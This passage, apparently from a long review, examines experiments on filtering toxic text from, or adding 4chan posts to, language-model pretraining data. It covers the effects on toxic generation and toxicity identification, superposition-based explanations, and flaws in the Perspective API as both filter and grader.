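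The researchers measured toxic generation on the ToxiGen prompts for every mixture. They describe toxicity as rising as the share of 4chan data increases from 0% to 20%, and they call the series an upward curve. They don't comment separately on the 25% mixture, and they give exact scores for the untreated base models only at 0% and 10%. The direction is therefore clear up to a nominal 20%, but it is less clear whether toxicity keeps rising or levels off after that. For RealToxicityPrompts, the table has only two scores, which show an increase but not the shape of a curve.

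Unlike the filtering experiments, this experiment had two runs per mixture, which gives some protection against an unusual result. Two runs are still too few for a good estimate of how much identical models differ by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain a rise of 15 points, but it could explain small differences between neighboring doses, just as it could between neighboring filter thresholds.

### Identification improves without fine-tuning

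The identification test prompted each base model with four labelled ToxiGen texts and asked it to answer "yes" or "no" to whether another text was toxic. The correct answers came from human annotators' ratings, with any text rated above 2.5 counted as toxic. So unlike most measurements in these experiments, this one doesn't depend on Perspective.

Li and colleagues report that toxicity identification improved consistently as the share of 4chan text increased. They plot the accuracies without listing them, so their paper shows the direction of the effect more clearly than its size.

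In the filtering experiments, ToxiGen results barely changed, possibly because fine-tuning made up for what the models had missed in pretraining. The Olmo models were instead given four examples in a prompt, which teach a model little beyond the format of the answer. They had to rely mainly on what they had learned in pretraining, so differences in pretraining were more likely to affect their results.

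However, accuracy on yes-or-no questions can rise merely because a model changes how often it gives each answer. If 60 of 100 texts are harmless, a model that switches from always answering "yes" to always answering "no" raises its accuracy from 40% to 60%, though it still can't tell the texts apart. AUC would not have this problem. Classifiers that Li and colleagues trained on the models' internal activations also did better with 4chan data, which makes it more likely that the improvement is real.

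### General ability stays about the same

Li and colleagues also ran the base models on eight standard benchmarks, most of which test science knowledge, reading or common sense. The table shows accuracy in percent for each nominal share of 4chan text.

| Benchmark | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge (harder science questions) | 26 | 26 | 25 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
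| ARC Easy (easier science questions) | 52 | 49 | 50 | 51 | 51 | 49 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 58 | 56 | 50 | 54 | 57 | 55 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 48 | 48 | 49 | 49 | 49 | 48 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 30 | 32 | 32 | 30 | 30 | 32 |
| PIQA (everyday physical common sense) | 70 | 69 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 79 | 79 | 80 | 79 | 79 | 79 |
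| Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 52 | 53 | 52 | 51 | 53 | 52 |
| Mean | 52 | 52 | 51 | 51 | 52 | 51 |

The mean is flat, but some of these tests could hardly have shown any harm. All the models score close to chance on Winogrande, which has two options per question, and ARC Challenge, which usually has four. The 10% model scores exactly at chance on BoolQ. The other five benchmarks are more informative, and their average stays between 55.4% and 56.2% at every dose.

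BoolQ is the only benchmark with large swings. Accuracy falls from 58% to 50% at a share of 10%, then returns to 57% at 20%. Since BoolQ also requires yes-or-no answers, these swings suggest that the accuracy of such models can shift by several points in that format for reasons unrelated to ability. A consistent improvement across all the mixtures, as on ToxiGen, is better evidence than a difference between any two of them.

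The models' ability to predict ordinary web text also changed very little. On a sample of OpenWebText, the average prediction error, or cross-entropy loss, was 2.60 for the C4-only model and 2.62 for the 10% model. These losses are equivalent to choosing among about 13.5 and 13.7 equally likely tokens at each step, respectively. The extra 4chan text made the training run longer but did not make the model better at predicting ordinary text.

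These results also help explain the losses in question answering under strict filters. If toxic text itself helped with general knowledge, adding 4chan posts should have raised scores on the eight benchmarks, but it did not. The losses more likely come from removing long, fairly well-written documents, which have little in common with short 4chan posts full of slang. This is an inference from two experiments that used different tests and models, and neither tested it.

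### Comparison with the removal experiments

The two designs agree on the direction of both main effects. They differ in almost everything else:

| | Longpre and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the data | Remove documents by toxicity score | Add posts from 4chan |
| Model size | 1.5 billion parameters | Nominally 1 billion |
| Training length | About 185 billion tokens for every model | 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens |
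| Runs per setting | One | Two |
| Toxic text | Web pages, books and other documents that score above a threshold | Posts from one political forum |
| Range of toxic share | 0% to 26% of C4 scoring above 0.5 | 0% to nominally 25% from 4chan, or roughly 1% to 8.5% scoring above 0.5 |
| Toxic generation | Share of prompts or continuations with a toxic result | Apparently the average toxicity score |
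| Toxicity identification | AUC after fine-tuning on three datasets | Accuracy on ToxiGen with four examples in the prompt |

The agreement is useful because each design rules out an explanation that the other leaves open. Longpre and colleagues trained all their models for the same number of steps, so longer training cannot explain why the models with more toxic data were better at identifying toxicity. Li and colleagues gave all their models the same amount of C4, so a loss of clean text cannot explain their result. Attributing both findings to something other than the toxic documents would require separate explanations for the removal and addition experiments, or another factor that changed in both. Subject matter is one candidate, since filtering out toxic text and adding text from /pol/ both change how much training text is about sex, politics or minorities.

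The addition experiment also offers evidence on whether moderate filters weaken identification specifically or only as part of a general decline. In the Olmo models, identification improved while general ability stayed nearly constant. This fits a specific effect, in which training on abusive text, or at least on text from places where people write it, helps a model recognise abuse.

The two sets of results still should not be placed on a single curve, because their starting points differ. Li and colleagues describe their C4 as already filtered for toxic content, which suggests the original version, filtered with a word list. Their starting point would then resemble Longpre and colleagues' word-list model more than the model trained on full C4. Li and colleagues also added a kind of text that is scarce in C4, rather than restoring the documents that a filter had removed.

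The estimated effect per percentage point of toxic text also depends on which text counts as toxic. On C4, ordinary filters changed toxic generation by about 1.4% to 2.2% per point. In the Olmo models, raising the share of 4chan text from 0% to 10% changed it by about 2% per point on ToxiGen prompts and 4.8% on RealToxicityPrompts, if all the 4chan text counts as toxic. If only posts that score above 0.5 count, the figures are about 5% and 13%. The effect of 4chan text could therefore be similar to that of the toxic text in C4 or several times as strong.

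## Why would a model need toxic text to recognise toxicity?

Toxic text in pretraining data isn't labelled as toxic, so it is not obvious why training on it should make a model better at recognising toxicity. Li and colleagues propose that a model forms an internal representation of toxicity by learning to predict toxic text, and that this representation stays mixed up with unrelated concepts if toxic text is rare. Their experiments give stronger evidence for the first claim than for the second.

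### From predicting words to recognising abuse

During training, a model might have to predict the word that follows "Once again our councillors have shown that they are complete". The next word might be "idiots" in a hostile post or "professionals" in a letter of thanks. The model predicts better if its internal state differs between the two kinds of text. Over many such predictions, training can produce a pattern of internal activity, called a feature, that is stronger for hostile text than for other text.

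This activity consists of lists of numbers, called activations, that the model computes for each token. A list of 1,024 numbers describes a point in a 1,024-dimensional space. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each feature corresponds to a direction in that space, and the further the activations lie in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

A model can use a toxicity feature to choose its next word, and a classifier can use the same feature to label a text. Toxic generation and toxicity identification should then rise and fall together, as they did when researchers removed toxic text from pretraining data and when they added it. Li and colleagues found some direct evidence for this link through steering: when they shifted activations along directions associated with toxicity, the models wrote less toxic text.

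Recognising toxic text and generating it probably rely on mechanisms that only partly overlap. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes features that mainly respond to the input from features that mainly affect the output. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) impaired safety-trained models' ability to produce harmful responses while leaving their ability to recognise harm largely intact.

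### Why rare features might share directions

A model probably has far more features to represent than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) examined this problem in very small networks. When features were present in most inputs, a network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from most inputs, the network represented more features than it had dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This works because rare features seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere.

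Interference still causes errors. If the direction for toxicity overlaps strongly with the direction for sports reports, a harmless match report will also produce a high reading for toxicity. Li and colleagues suggest that the toxicity direction may overlap strongly with others in a model trained on C4, because the corpus contains so little toxic text.

Other work makes the idea plausible. In the toy models of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), the most important features were nearly perpendicular and the less important ones overlapped more. Frequency may also matter within a single word. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2018 proof by Arora and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, an ambiguous word's vector is roughly the sum of the vectors for its senses, weighted by how often each sense occurs. If "snowflake" appears mostly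 in weather reports in a filtered corpus, its sense as an insult will contribute little to the word's vector.

### Measuring the overlap

Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are unit vectors in the directions of two features, so their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. An entanglement of 0 means that a feature is perpendicular to all others, and 1 means that it lies on the same line as another. The formula takes the absolute value because features with opposite directions are also entangled, as increasing one reduces the other.

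When features share a limited space, making one more distinct can make others more entangled. For example, three directions in a plane each have an entanglement of 0.5 if they are spread as evenly as possible. If two of them are only 20 degrees apart and the third is at 80 degrees to both, the third's entanglement falls to 0.17, but that of the other two rises to 0.94.

The Welch bound limits how well N features can fit into M dimensions when N is larger than M. The most entangled feature must have an entanglement of at least

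√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

For 12 features in four dimensions, this is √(8/44), or about 0.43. Li and colleagues also treat this value as the minimum for the average. It holds for the root-mean-square average, but individual features can fall below it. The bound is also slightly too low here, because a set of directions reaches it only if all the overlaps are equal. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* puts the limit for such sets at about M²/2 directions in M dimensions, which is eight in four dimensions.

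High entanglement is not always harmful. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) argues that interference also depends on which features are active together and how strongly. Two overlapping features that never occur in the same text cause little confusion. Some overlap may even be useful. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) suggests that it can reflect real relations in meaning, and toxicity is related to anger. Frequency also doesn't guarantee a separate direction. In one model in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), the 522 most frequent words were stored in a form of superposition that can exploit correlations between words.

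### The toy experiment

Li and colleagues trained tiny transformers on artificial sequences to test whether more data makes a feature less entangled. The sequences came from three cyclic Markov chains, which shared the same four states but had different rules for moving between them. One chain might repeat A, B, C, D, while another repeats A, B, D, C. After "A, B", a model can predict the next letter only if its activations reflect which chain produced the sequence.

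Each chain produces four distinct sequences, one for each starting point, for a total of 12 features. The transformer had four layers and only four dimensions for its main internal representation, so the features had to overlap. Li and colleagues reduced the amount of data from one chain and then raised it in steps, training ten models with different random seeds on each mixture. They estimated the feature directions with probes, which are simple linear classifiers trained on a model's activations.

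The rare chain's features started out more entangled than the others. As their share of the data grew, their entanglement fell towards the other features' average of about 0.8. This matches the prediction, but 0.8 is almost twice the Welch bound. Twelve directions chosen at random in four dimensions would have an average entanglement of about 0.84, so even the well-represented features were hardly better separated than random ones. The setting is crowded and artificial, and the study does not report whether lower entanglement made the chains easier to tell apart.

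### Probes in the larger models

Li and colleagues also used probes to compare an Olmo model trained only on C4 with one trained on the 25% 4chan mixture. Each model has 384 attention heads, which combine information from different positions in a text. For each head, the researchers recorded activations at the last token of 8,960 ToxiGen texts, trained a probe on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest.

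On average, the probes were more accurate in the model trained with 4chan posts. The reported 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.67 to 1.18, with a p-value of 0.0002. The paper gives no unit, but the interval must be in percentage points, since accuracy as a fraction cannot exceed 1. The average gain is therefore about 0.9 points, or 17 more correct answers on the roughly 1,800 test texts. The interval and p-value may come from different methods, because an ordinary test on hundreds of heads with an interval this narrow would give a p-value far below 0.0002.

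Either way, the statistics treat the heads as the sample, and all the heads come from two trained models. The statistics suggest that the difference is more than noise in the probes, but they don't show how much it would vary between training runs.

The 4chan model also had more heads with high probe accuracy. This may matter more than the average, since a model can use only its best heads. But a probe measures how well a straight boundary separates toxic from harmless texts, not entanglement. Probe accuracy could rise because the toxicity feature became stronger, even if it overlapped with other features as much as before. Li and colleagues did not report entanglement for the Olmo models, and nobody knows how many features such a model has. The probe results support the claim that toxic text improves the representation of toxicity, but they don't show whether reduced superposition is the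 reason.

A further test gives only weak evidence. Li and colleagues trained probes on a dataset of toxic comments and listed the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to the best probe direction in each model. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the C4 model and 11 for the 4chan model. The first list includes "fool" and "hate", and the second "stupid" and "mock", but most entries in both are word fragments or ordinary words. The count also depends on judgement, because both lists include names of ethnic or sexual groups, which are toxic only in some contexts. Even if the tokens were independent observations, chance could easily produce a gap of five.

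### Evidence from facts

Li and colleagues describe their work as extending *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025), which studies facts. Some facts have a simple form inside a model. For example, the same linear transformation may map the activations for "Miles Davis" to those for "trumpet" and the activations for other musicians to those for their instruments.

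Merullo and colleagues analysed 24 such relations in three models and counted how often the two halves of each fact occurred together in the training data. They then edited the activations for one subject and checked whether the model gave the answer that belonged to another. The success rate of these edits correlated strongly with the average number of co-occurrences (r = 0.82). The edits worked more than 90% of the time once that average reached about 1,000 for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J (six billion parameters) and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. It made no difference whether a model reached that number early or late in training.

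More recent studies also link frequency to factual recall. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact appears strongly predicts recall across languages and six stages of OLMo's training. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) treats recall as depending on the strength of a fact's signal, which grows with frequency, relative to interference from other facts. It uses superposition to motivate its formula, so a good fit would not prove that superposition is the cause.

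Toxicity differs from these facts in how often it appears. If 0.6% of C4 documents are toxic, the C4-only Olmo model's 20.1 billion training tokens would include about 120,000 toxic documents, even at 1,000 tokens per document. The thresholds for facts may not apply to toxicity, but that is a large number of examples from which to learn a general feature for abuse. The frequency argument is more convincing for narrower features, such as a coded insult or a particular stereotype, which may appear only a few times in a filtered corpus.

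A model can also perform well without a clean linear representation. When asked which constellation a star belongs to, OLMo-7B was right 84% of the time after five examples, but the edits worked only 44% of the time. The stars and their constellations had occurred together only about 21 times on average. A model might likewise recognise some rare forms of abuse without such a representation.

### A test with medical text

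In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) studied a closely comparable case by filtering medical content out of educational web pages and training models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Probes on these models were only marginally worse at telling medical from non-medical text than probes on models trained on unfiltered data, and the gap closed as the models grew.

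Rathi and Radford argue that recognising medical text differs from recognising toxicity, which would explain why this result seems to contradict the claim that a model needs examples of a kind of text to recognise it. A model without medical training can pick out medical terms because they are unfamiliar, but the words in a toxic sentence are mostly familiar from harmless contexts. Their explanation fits a second test, in which the filtered models had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease because both subjects were unfamiliar. Recognising toxicity often requires similarly fine distinctions, such as between a joke about a minority and a joke at its expense. The medical results therefore suggest that a model can notice unfamiliar material without training on it, but needs examples to make distinctions within it.

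### Why fine-tuned identification falls so little

Filtering C4 at T = 0.5 lowered the identification score by only 1.8%. If toxic text builds the features for recognising toxicity, those features may have survived because the filter left plenty of toxic text behind. Toxic generation would still fall much further, because a base model reproduces the frequency of abuse in its training text, even if it can represent abuse well.

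A classifier can also detect toxicity quite easily when it is moderately entangled with other features. Suppose toxicity and one unrelated feature have a cosine similarity of 0.8. The classifier can measure activations along a direction perpendicular to the unrelated feature, which removes the interference and keeps 60% of the toxicity signal. This gets harder when many features overlap at once.

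A rival explanation is that fine-tuning supplied most of what the filter had removed. In experiments by Longpre and colleagues on the age of training data, a one-year mismatch between fine-tuning and test data lowered the large model's performance by 2.8 points on average, compared with 0.4 points for a one-year mismatch in pretraining. Fine-tuning had a much larger effect, but it did not erase the effect of pretraining.

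Probing the filtered models before fine-tuning could separate the two explanations. If the features survived filtering, probes should do almost as well at T = 0.5 as on the unfiltered model. If fine-tuning rebuilt the features, the gap in probe accuracy should be large at first and shrink as the model trains on more labelled texts. Longpre and colleagues did not run this comparison. The probes on the Olmo models suggest that the gap before fine-tuning may be small, since even a 25% share of 4chan posts raised average accuracy by only about 0.9 points. But that experiment added text instead of removing it, and the average covers all heads, so the best ones may have gained more.

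It would also help to fine-tune the models on one kind of toxicity, such as the stereotypes in Social Bias Frames, and test them on another, such as the deliberately misleading hate speech in DynaHate. Fine-tuning can fill gaps left by pretraining most easily where the labelled examples cover them. If the models pretrained on more toxic text did clearly better on the unfamiliar kind but about equally well on the familiar one, their advantage would have to come from pretraining. The small losses that Longpre and colleagues measured would then understate what filtering removes.

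## Could something other than toxic text explain the results?

Besides removing toxic text, a toxicity filter changes what the remaining text is about, how varied it is and how often a model trains on each document. Longpre and colleagues also tested filters that weren't based on toxicity. Some of these changed toxicity identification about as much as a moderate toxicity filter did, but none reduced toxic generation nearly as much as a strict toxicity filter did.

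### Filtering for quality instead of toxicity

The quality filter uses the same classifier as Google's models PaLM and GLaM. The classifier scores text from 0 for high quality, meaning it resembles Wikipedia or books, to 1 for low quality. Longpre and colleagues removed the C4 documents that scored above 0.975, 0.95, 0.9 or 0.7. They also trained a model on an inversely filtered corpus, with the documents that scored below 0.5 removed. For comparison, the last row of the table repeats the results for a toxicity filter.

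| Filter on C4 | Removed | Identification score | Generation score | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, inverse (0.5) | 26.7% | −0.9% | +9.7% | −3.1% |
| Quality, 0.975 | 9.4% | −0.1% | +7.3% | +2.5% |
| Quality, 0.95 | 16.1% | +1.1% | +10.4% | +1.0% |
| Quality, 0.9 | 26.7% | +1.2% | +11.1% | +1.2% |
| Quality, 0.7 | 54.4% | +1.8% | +9.6% | +0.7% |
| Toxicity, 0.5 | 24.2% | −1.8% | −35.0% | −2.0% |

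At its strictest threshold, the quality filter raised the identification score by 1.8%, the same amount that the toxicity filter at T = 0.5 lowered it. But Longpre and colleagues found little difference in toxicity, profanity or sexual content between documents the quality classifier rated high and those it rated low, so something other than the toxic share probably improved identification. A general gain in ability doesn't explain this well either, because question answering gained most from the mildest quality filter, while identification was still improving at the strictest.

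Toxic generation rose whether Longpre and colleagues removed the lowest-quality documents or the highest-quality ones. If a higher share of toxic text caused both increases, medium-quality documents would have to be more toxic than both the lowest-quality and the highest-quality ones. Longpre and colleagues call the result unexpected and conclude that a single measure of quality cannot explain it.

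A 10% rise in toxic generation therefore doesn't prove that a model saw more toxic text, and the 15.6% rise under the inverse toxicity filter is only slightly larger. The falls of 35% and 52% under strict toxicity filters are much harder to explain this way, because no quality filter lowered toxic generation.

### Removing whole sources

Longpre and colleagues also divided the Pile into nine kinds of source and trained one model without each of them:

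| Source removed | Share of the Pile | Identification score | Generation score | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social (subtitles, chat logs, emails) | 1.2% | +0.1% | +0.4% | +0.4% |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | −0.4% | +4.2% | −0.3% |
| Books | 6.9% | −1.3% | −6.2% | −2.7% |
| OpenWeb (pages linked from Reddit) | 6.9% | −1.5% | −5.2% | −1.4% |
| Legal | 9.0% | −0.4% | +0.8% | −0.6% |
| Academic | 12.9% | 0.0% | −1.2% | +0.2% |
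| PubMed (biomedical articles) | 14.9% | −0.2% | −0.2% | −1.2% |
| Code and mathematics | 19.1% | +0.2% | +0.6% | −0.1% |
| Common Crawl (general web pages) | 26.9% | −1.9% | −2.1% | −4.8% |

Removing Books, OpenWeb or Common Crawl lowered both toxicity scores more than removing any other source. Longpre and colleagues had found the highest concentrations of toxic text in web pages and books, so one would expect this pattern if toxic text is the cause.

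However, the same three removals also hurt question answering the most. Across the nine models, the identification score correlates more strongly with question answering (r = 0.89) than with toxic generation (r = 0.65). Nine models are too few to establish that difference, and the gap shrinks without the Common Crawl model (0.82 against 0.74). Still, books and web pages may well help identification because they cover many subjects and styles, whether or not they contain abuse.

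The two toxicity scores also don't fall in proportion. Removing Common Crawl caused the largest loss in identification but lowered toxic generation by only 2.1%. Removing Books, which is about a quarter of the size, lowered toxic generation three times as much. Toxic text could still explain both results if different kinds of it matter for each ability, though nobody has tested this. For instance, a novel with crude dialogue might teach a model to swear, while arguments in comment sections might teach it to recognize hostility towards a group.

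### Less text, repeated more often

Because training length was fixed, the C4 model filtered at T = 0.3 trained on each remaining document about 1.6 times as often as the unfiltered model did. This repetition and the reduced variety of text, rather than the loss of toxic text, may have weakened the model's ability to identify toxicity.

The models probably didn't see much repeated text. The Pile contains 825 GB of text, or roughly 200 billion tokens at four characters per token. In 185 billion tokens of training, the unfiltered Pile model would have seen most documents about once, and the model at T = 0.3 would have seen them about one and a half times. The real figures are somewhat higher because the researchers removed near-duplicates first.

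Removing a large amount of text does not necessarily weaken identification. Removing all code and mathematics, 19.1% of the Pile, changed the identification score by +0.2%, and removing PubMed changed it by −0.2%. The quality filter at 0.7 removed more than half of C4. The model trained on the remaining documents repeated them 2.2 times as often as the unfiltered model did, but still had the best identification score of all the quality-filtered models.

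These comparisons are inconclusive because each removal was selective. Removing computer code may not affect a model's ability to recognise insults, but removing an equal amount of ordinary web text might. The quality filter could also have caused some harm through repetition and offset it by removing spam.

The experiment lacks a control that removes documents at random. For the filter at T = 0.3, the control would be a model trained for the same number of steps on a random 60.8% of C4. If its identification score also fell by about 5%, the loss of text would explain the drop. If its score hardly changed, the drop would have to come from which documents the filter removed. Because toxic documents tend to be long, a better control would remove random documents similar in length to those the filter removed.

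The 4chan experiment kept the amount of C4 constant, so data volume is less likely to explain the whole effect. The experiment doesn't show how much of the loss in the removal experiment came from volume.

### One run per setting

Two models trained on identical data can differ by chance, because training involves random choices such as the initial weights. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't repeat their experiments because pretraining is expensive. But the second set of results for the unfiltered C4 model, which they report alongside the quality filters, gives a rough idea of the noise. It differs from the first set on Social Bias Frames and also on the third round of DynaHate, where the AUC is 87.4 instead of 89.0.

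The next table recalculates the effect of the toxicity filters with the baseline from the quality results.

| Toxicity filter on C4 | Identification score, toxicity baseline | Identification score, quality baseline | Social Bias Frames, toxicity baseline | Social Bias Frames, quality baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse (0.06) | +1.4% | +1.5% | +2.0 points | +0.1 points |
| T = 0.95 | −0.7% | −0.5% | −0.5 points | −2.4 points |
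| T = 0.9 | −0.9% | −0.7% | −0.8 points | −2.7 points |
| T = 0.7 | −1.6% | −1.4% | −0.7 points | −2.6 points |
| T = 0.5 | −1.8% | −1.6% | −1.4 points | −3.3 points |
| T = 0.3 | −5.2% | −5.1% | −1.8 points | −3.7 points |

Using the quality baseline hardly changes the averages, because it scores higher on Social Bias Frames but lower on DynaHate. The results for individual tests change considerably, though. With this baseline, the inverse filter's advantage comes almost entirely from DynaHate, and loose filters appear to make models worse at recognizing stereotypes without affecting their DynaHate results. Claims about which kind of toxicity a filter affects therefore depend heavily on the choice of baseline.

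Across the four identification tests, the differences between the baselines suggest a typical error of about 0.9 points in a single AUC. If the errors are independent, two models' average AUCs would have to differ by about 1.3 points to be distinguishable from noise. The average for C4 falls by 1.6 points at T = 0.5 and 4.6 points at T = 0.3, so both losses exceed that threshold, the first only narrowly. The error estimate uses only four pairs of scores and may be too low. Both baselines score exactly 41.8% on the non-toxic prompts, which suggests that they could be two evaluations of one pretrained model. If so, the differences between them would not include any variation between pretraining runs.

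The order of the results is more convincing than any single comparison. On both corpora, the identification score fell at every step from the full data to T = 0.3. If the filters had no effect, six models would come out in that order once in 720 attempts, and on both corpora about once in 518,000, so chance can't plausibly explain the trend. But stricter filters also remove more text, so the order alone can't separate the effect of toxicity from the effect of volume.

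Toxic generation is a noisier measure, mainly because of the identity prompts. If sampling errors are independent, the confidence intervals for these prompts alone allow the generation score to vary by roughly seven points between two Pile models. The 4.2% rise after removing Wikipedia and the falls after removing Books and OpenWeb are well within that range. The choice of baseline matters here too. With the toxicity baseline, the quality filters raise toxic generation by 3% to 6%, about half the published increase. The strictest toxicity filter still lowers toxic generation by about 51% with the quality baseline.

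### One scorer for filtering and grading

The Perspective API both selected the documents to remove and scored the models' output. Suppose a corpus contains 100 abusive documents, but the API misses 30 of them because the insults are veiled. The filter removes the other 70. A model trained on what remains may still write veiled insults, but the API will miss those too. Measured toxic generation would fall almost to zero even though 30 of the abusive documents were still in the training data.

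In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of circularity affects much of the research on language models. They reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the scorer, of which 29 used it to filter training data and 61 to evaluate language models. But this is a position paper, and they did not measure how much the circularity inflates any particular result.

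Circularity can't explain all of the results. The word-list filter didn't use Perspective, but it still lowered toxic generation by more than a quarter on both corpora. Li and colleagues chose their toxic text by its source, 4chan, and their models' output still received higher Perspective scores. Circularity affects the identification results less, because the labels in Social Bias Frames, ToxiGen and DynaHate don't come from Perspective.

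Still, Perspective and the word list both react too strongly to swear words. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) tested Perspective on 250 short texts of their own. It rated all 18 harmless texts with swear words as toxic. A sentence amazed that someone had surfed a 40-foot wave scored 67.2% because it included "freaking", while a claim that boys are better than girls at maths scored 24.6%. A filter at T = 0.3 would remove the surfing sentence and keep the stereotype. Part of the measured fall in toxic generation may therefore be a fall in swearing.

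The scorer found only 5% of the texts that the researchers considered toxic, but this figure says little about its performance on ordinary text. Piedras and colleagues wrote most of their examples to fool Perspective, in many cases keeping only those that scored below 0.5, and they rated the toxicity of the texts themselves. On 1,000 posts from an independent hate-speech test, Perspective did only slightly worse than GPT-3, with F1 scores of 0.48 and 0.52. (F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are truly hateful with the share of hateful texts that the system flags.)

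### What a score means, and how it changes

Perspective scores may also mean something different for web documents than for the comments Jigsaw trained the scorer on. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. Toxic text is much rarer in a web corpus, so the same score implies a lower probability that a text is toxic. If one document in 20 is toxic, then by Bayes' rule a document with a score of 0.9 has about a 32% chance of being toxic, compared with 5% for a score of 0.5 and 2% for a score of 0.3.

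With the correction, nearly all the C4 documents that score between 0.3 and 0.5 would be harmless, yet removing them with the strictest filter clearly lowered toxic generation. Some of that filter's effect could therefore come from losing text that merely resembles abuse, such as heated arguments or crude jokes. The one-in-20 figure is only an assumption, but the correction lowers the estimated chance that a document is toxic whenever fewer than half the documents are toxic.

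Hartmann and colleagues also report that the scorer reads only the first 501 characters of its input, a limit that its published documentation doesn't mention. If that limit applied when Longpre and colleagues filtered their corpora, each document passed or failed on roughly its first 90 words. A novel with a harmless opening would have stayed in the corpus whatever came later, so the filtered data would contain more toxic text than one would expect from the thresholds.

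Scores for the same text also change over time, because Jigsaw retrained the scorer without announcing every update. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the RealToxicityPrompts dataset in February 2023. The number of prompts counted as toxic fell 46%, from 21,744 in the published version, scored before September 2020, to 11,676 in the new one. They also rescored the existing output of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark then about six months old. The ranking by share of toxic output changed in 24 places, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd.

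Discussing this finding, Longpre and colleagues say most of their filtering and testing took place within a short period. Drift is therefore unlikely to have caused the differences between their models. It is a bigger problem when comparing studies from different years, because a threshold of 0.5 would remove different documents in 2020 than in 2023. Drift also changes which prompts count as toxic. If a study uses the original labels, nearly half of its "toxic" prompts would not count as toxic under the 2023 version.

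These problems will soon be harder to investigate. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the Perspective API will remain in service until December 31, 2026, but Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests after February. As of October 2026, existing users have less than three months left to score saved model outputs with the original tool. Hartmann and colleagues have released scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which will let researchers compare new classifiers with Perspective. The collection won't include scores for the output of new models, so future experiments will need a different grader.

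Human grading could also help settle the question of circularity. If Longpre and colleagues kept their models' continuations, annotators could rate the toxicity of a sample from the unfiltered and filtered models without knowing which model produced each one. If the human ratings fell by a similar amount, that would show that the filters reduced abuse in general and not only the kind that Perspective detects.

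### Harmless text that filters remove

A filter that wrongly flags harmless text removes it from the training data along with the abuse. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective too often flags African-American English, LGBTQ content and slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. In an early test by Jigsaw, the sentence "I am a gay man" counted as toxic.

Longpre and colleagues cite *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) as evidence that methods for reducing toxicity, including data filters, can make models worse at predicting text from underrepresented communities. According to Longpre and colleagues, the decline was largest when models were detoxified with a toxicity classifier, a method that Welbl and colleagues had found to reduce toxic output more than data filtering does.

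Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited four pretraining filters on sentences from about 103,000 web documents. The filters included the word list from the original C4 and a classifier trained on Jigsaw's data, but not Perspective. Among the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the word list had flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. It had flagged 61.4% of those mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. Another filter, a list of slurs, had a slight bias in the opposite direction on gender identity, flagging 3.5% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 5.7% of those mentioning cisgender people.

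These rates are easy to misread because they exclude sentences that no filter flagged. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences about each of two groups, and the word list flags 77 from each. If the four filters together flag 100 sentences about one group and 158 about the other, the word list's rates are 77% and 49%, even though it removes the same number from both. The audit shows that the word list accounts for a larger share of the flagged text about transgender people, but not how much more likely the list is to remove such text from a corpus.

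Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences. The students agreed with each other 85% of the time and would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. The 88.5% figure doesn't estimate the filters' usual error rate, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. The students also weighed the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it, so they sometimes wanted to keep texts that others might call offensive.

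Mistakes of this kind may be another reason why filtered models identify toxicity less well. A model may need plenty of harmless remarks about a minority to learn to tell them from hostile ones, and a biased filter removes both. If this were the main cause, the losses should be largest on ToxiGen, which deals entirely with minority groups, but ToxiGen results barely changed under any toxicity filter. That counts against the explanation, although fine-tuning on ToxiGen's own harmless examples could have hidden the loss. Researchers could test the explanation by having people check the flagged documents, returning the harmless ones to the corpus and training a new model. If identification recovered, the filter's mistakes would be the cause, and developers could avoid the loss without restoring any abusive text.

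## Do other experiments with graded filtering agree?

Other researchers have trained models on data filtered to different degrees. Whenever they measured toxic generation, filtering reduced it, and in one experiment human readers confirmed the decline. Fewer tested toxicity identification, and those results conflict.

### Very strict filters and human readers

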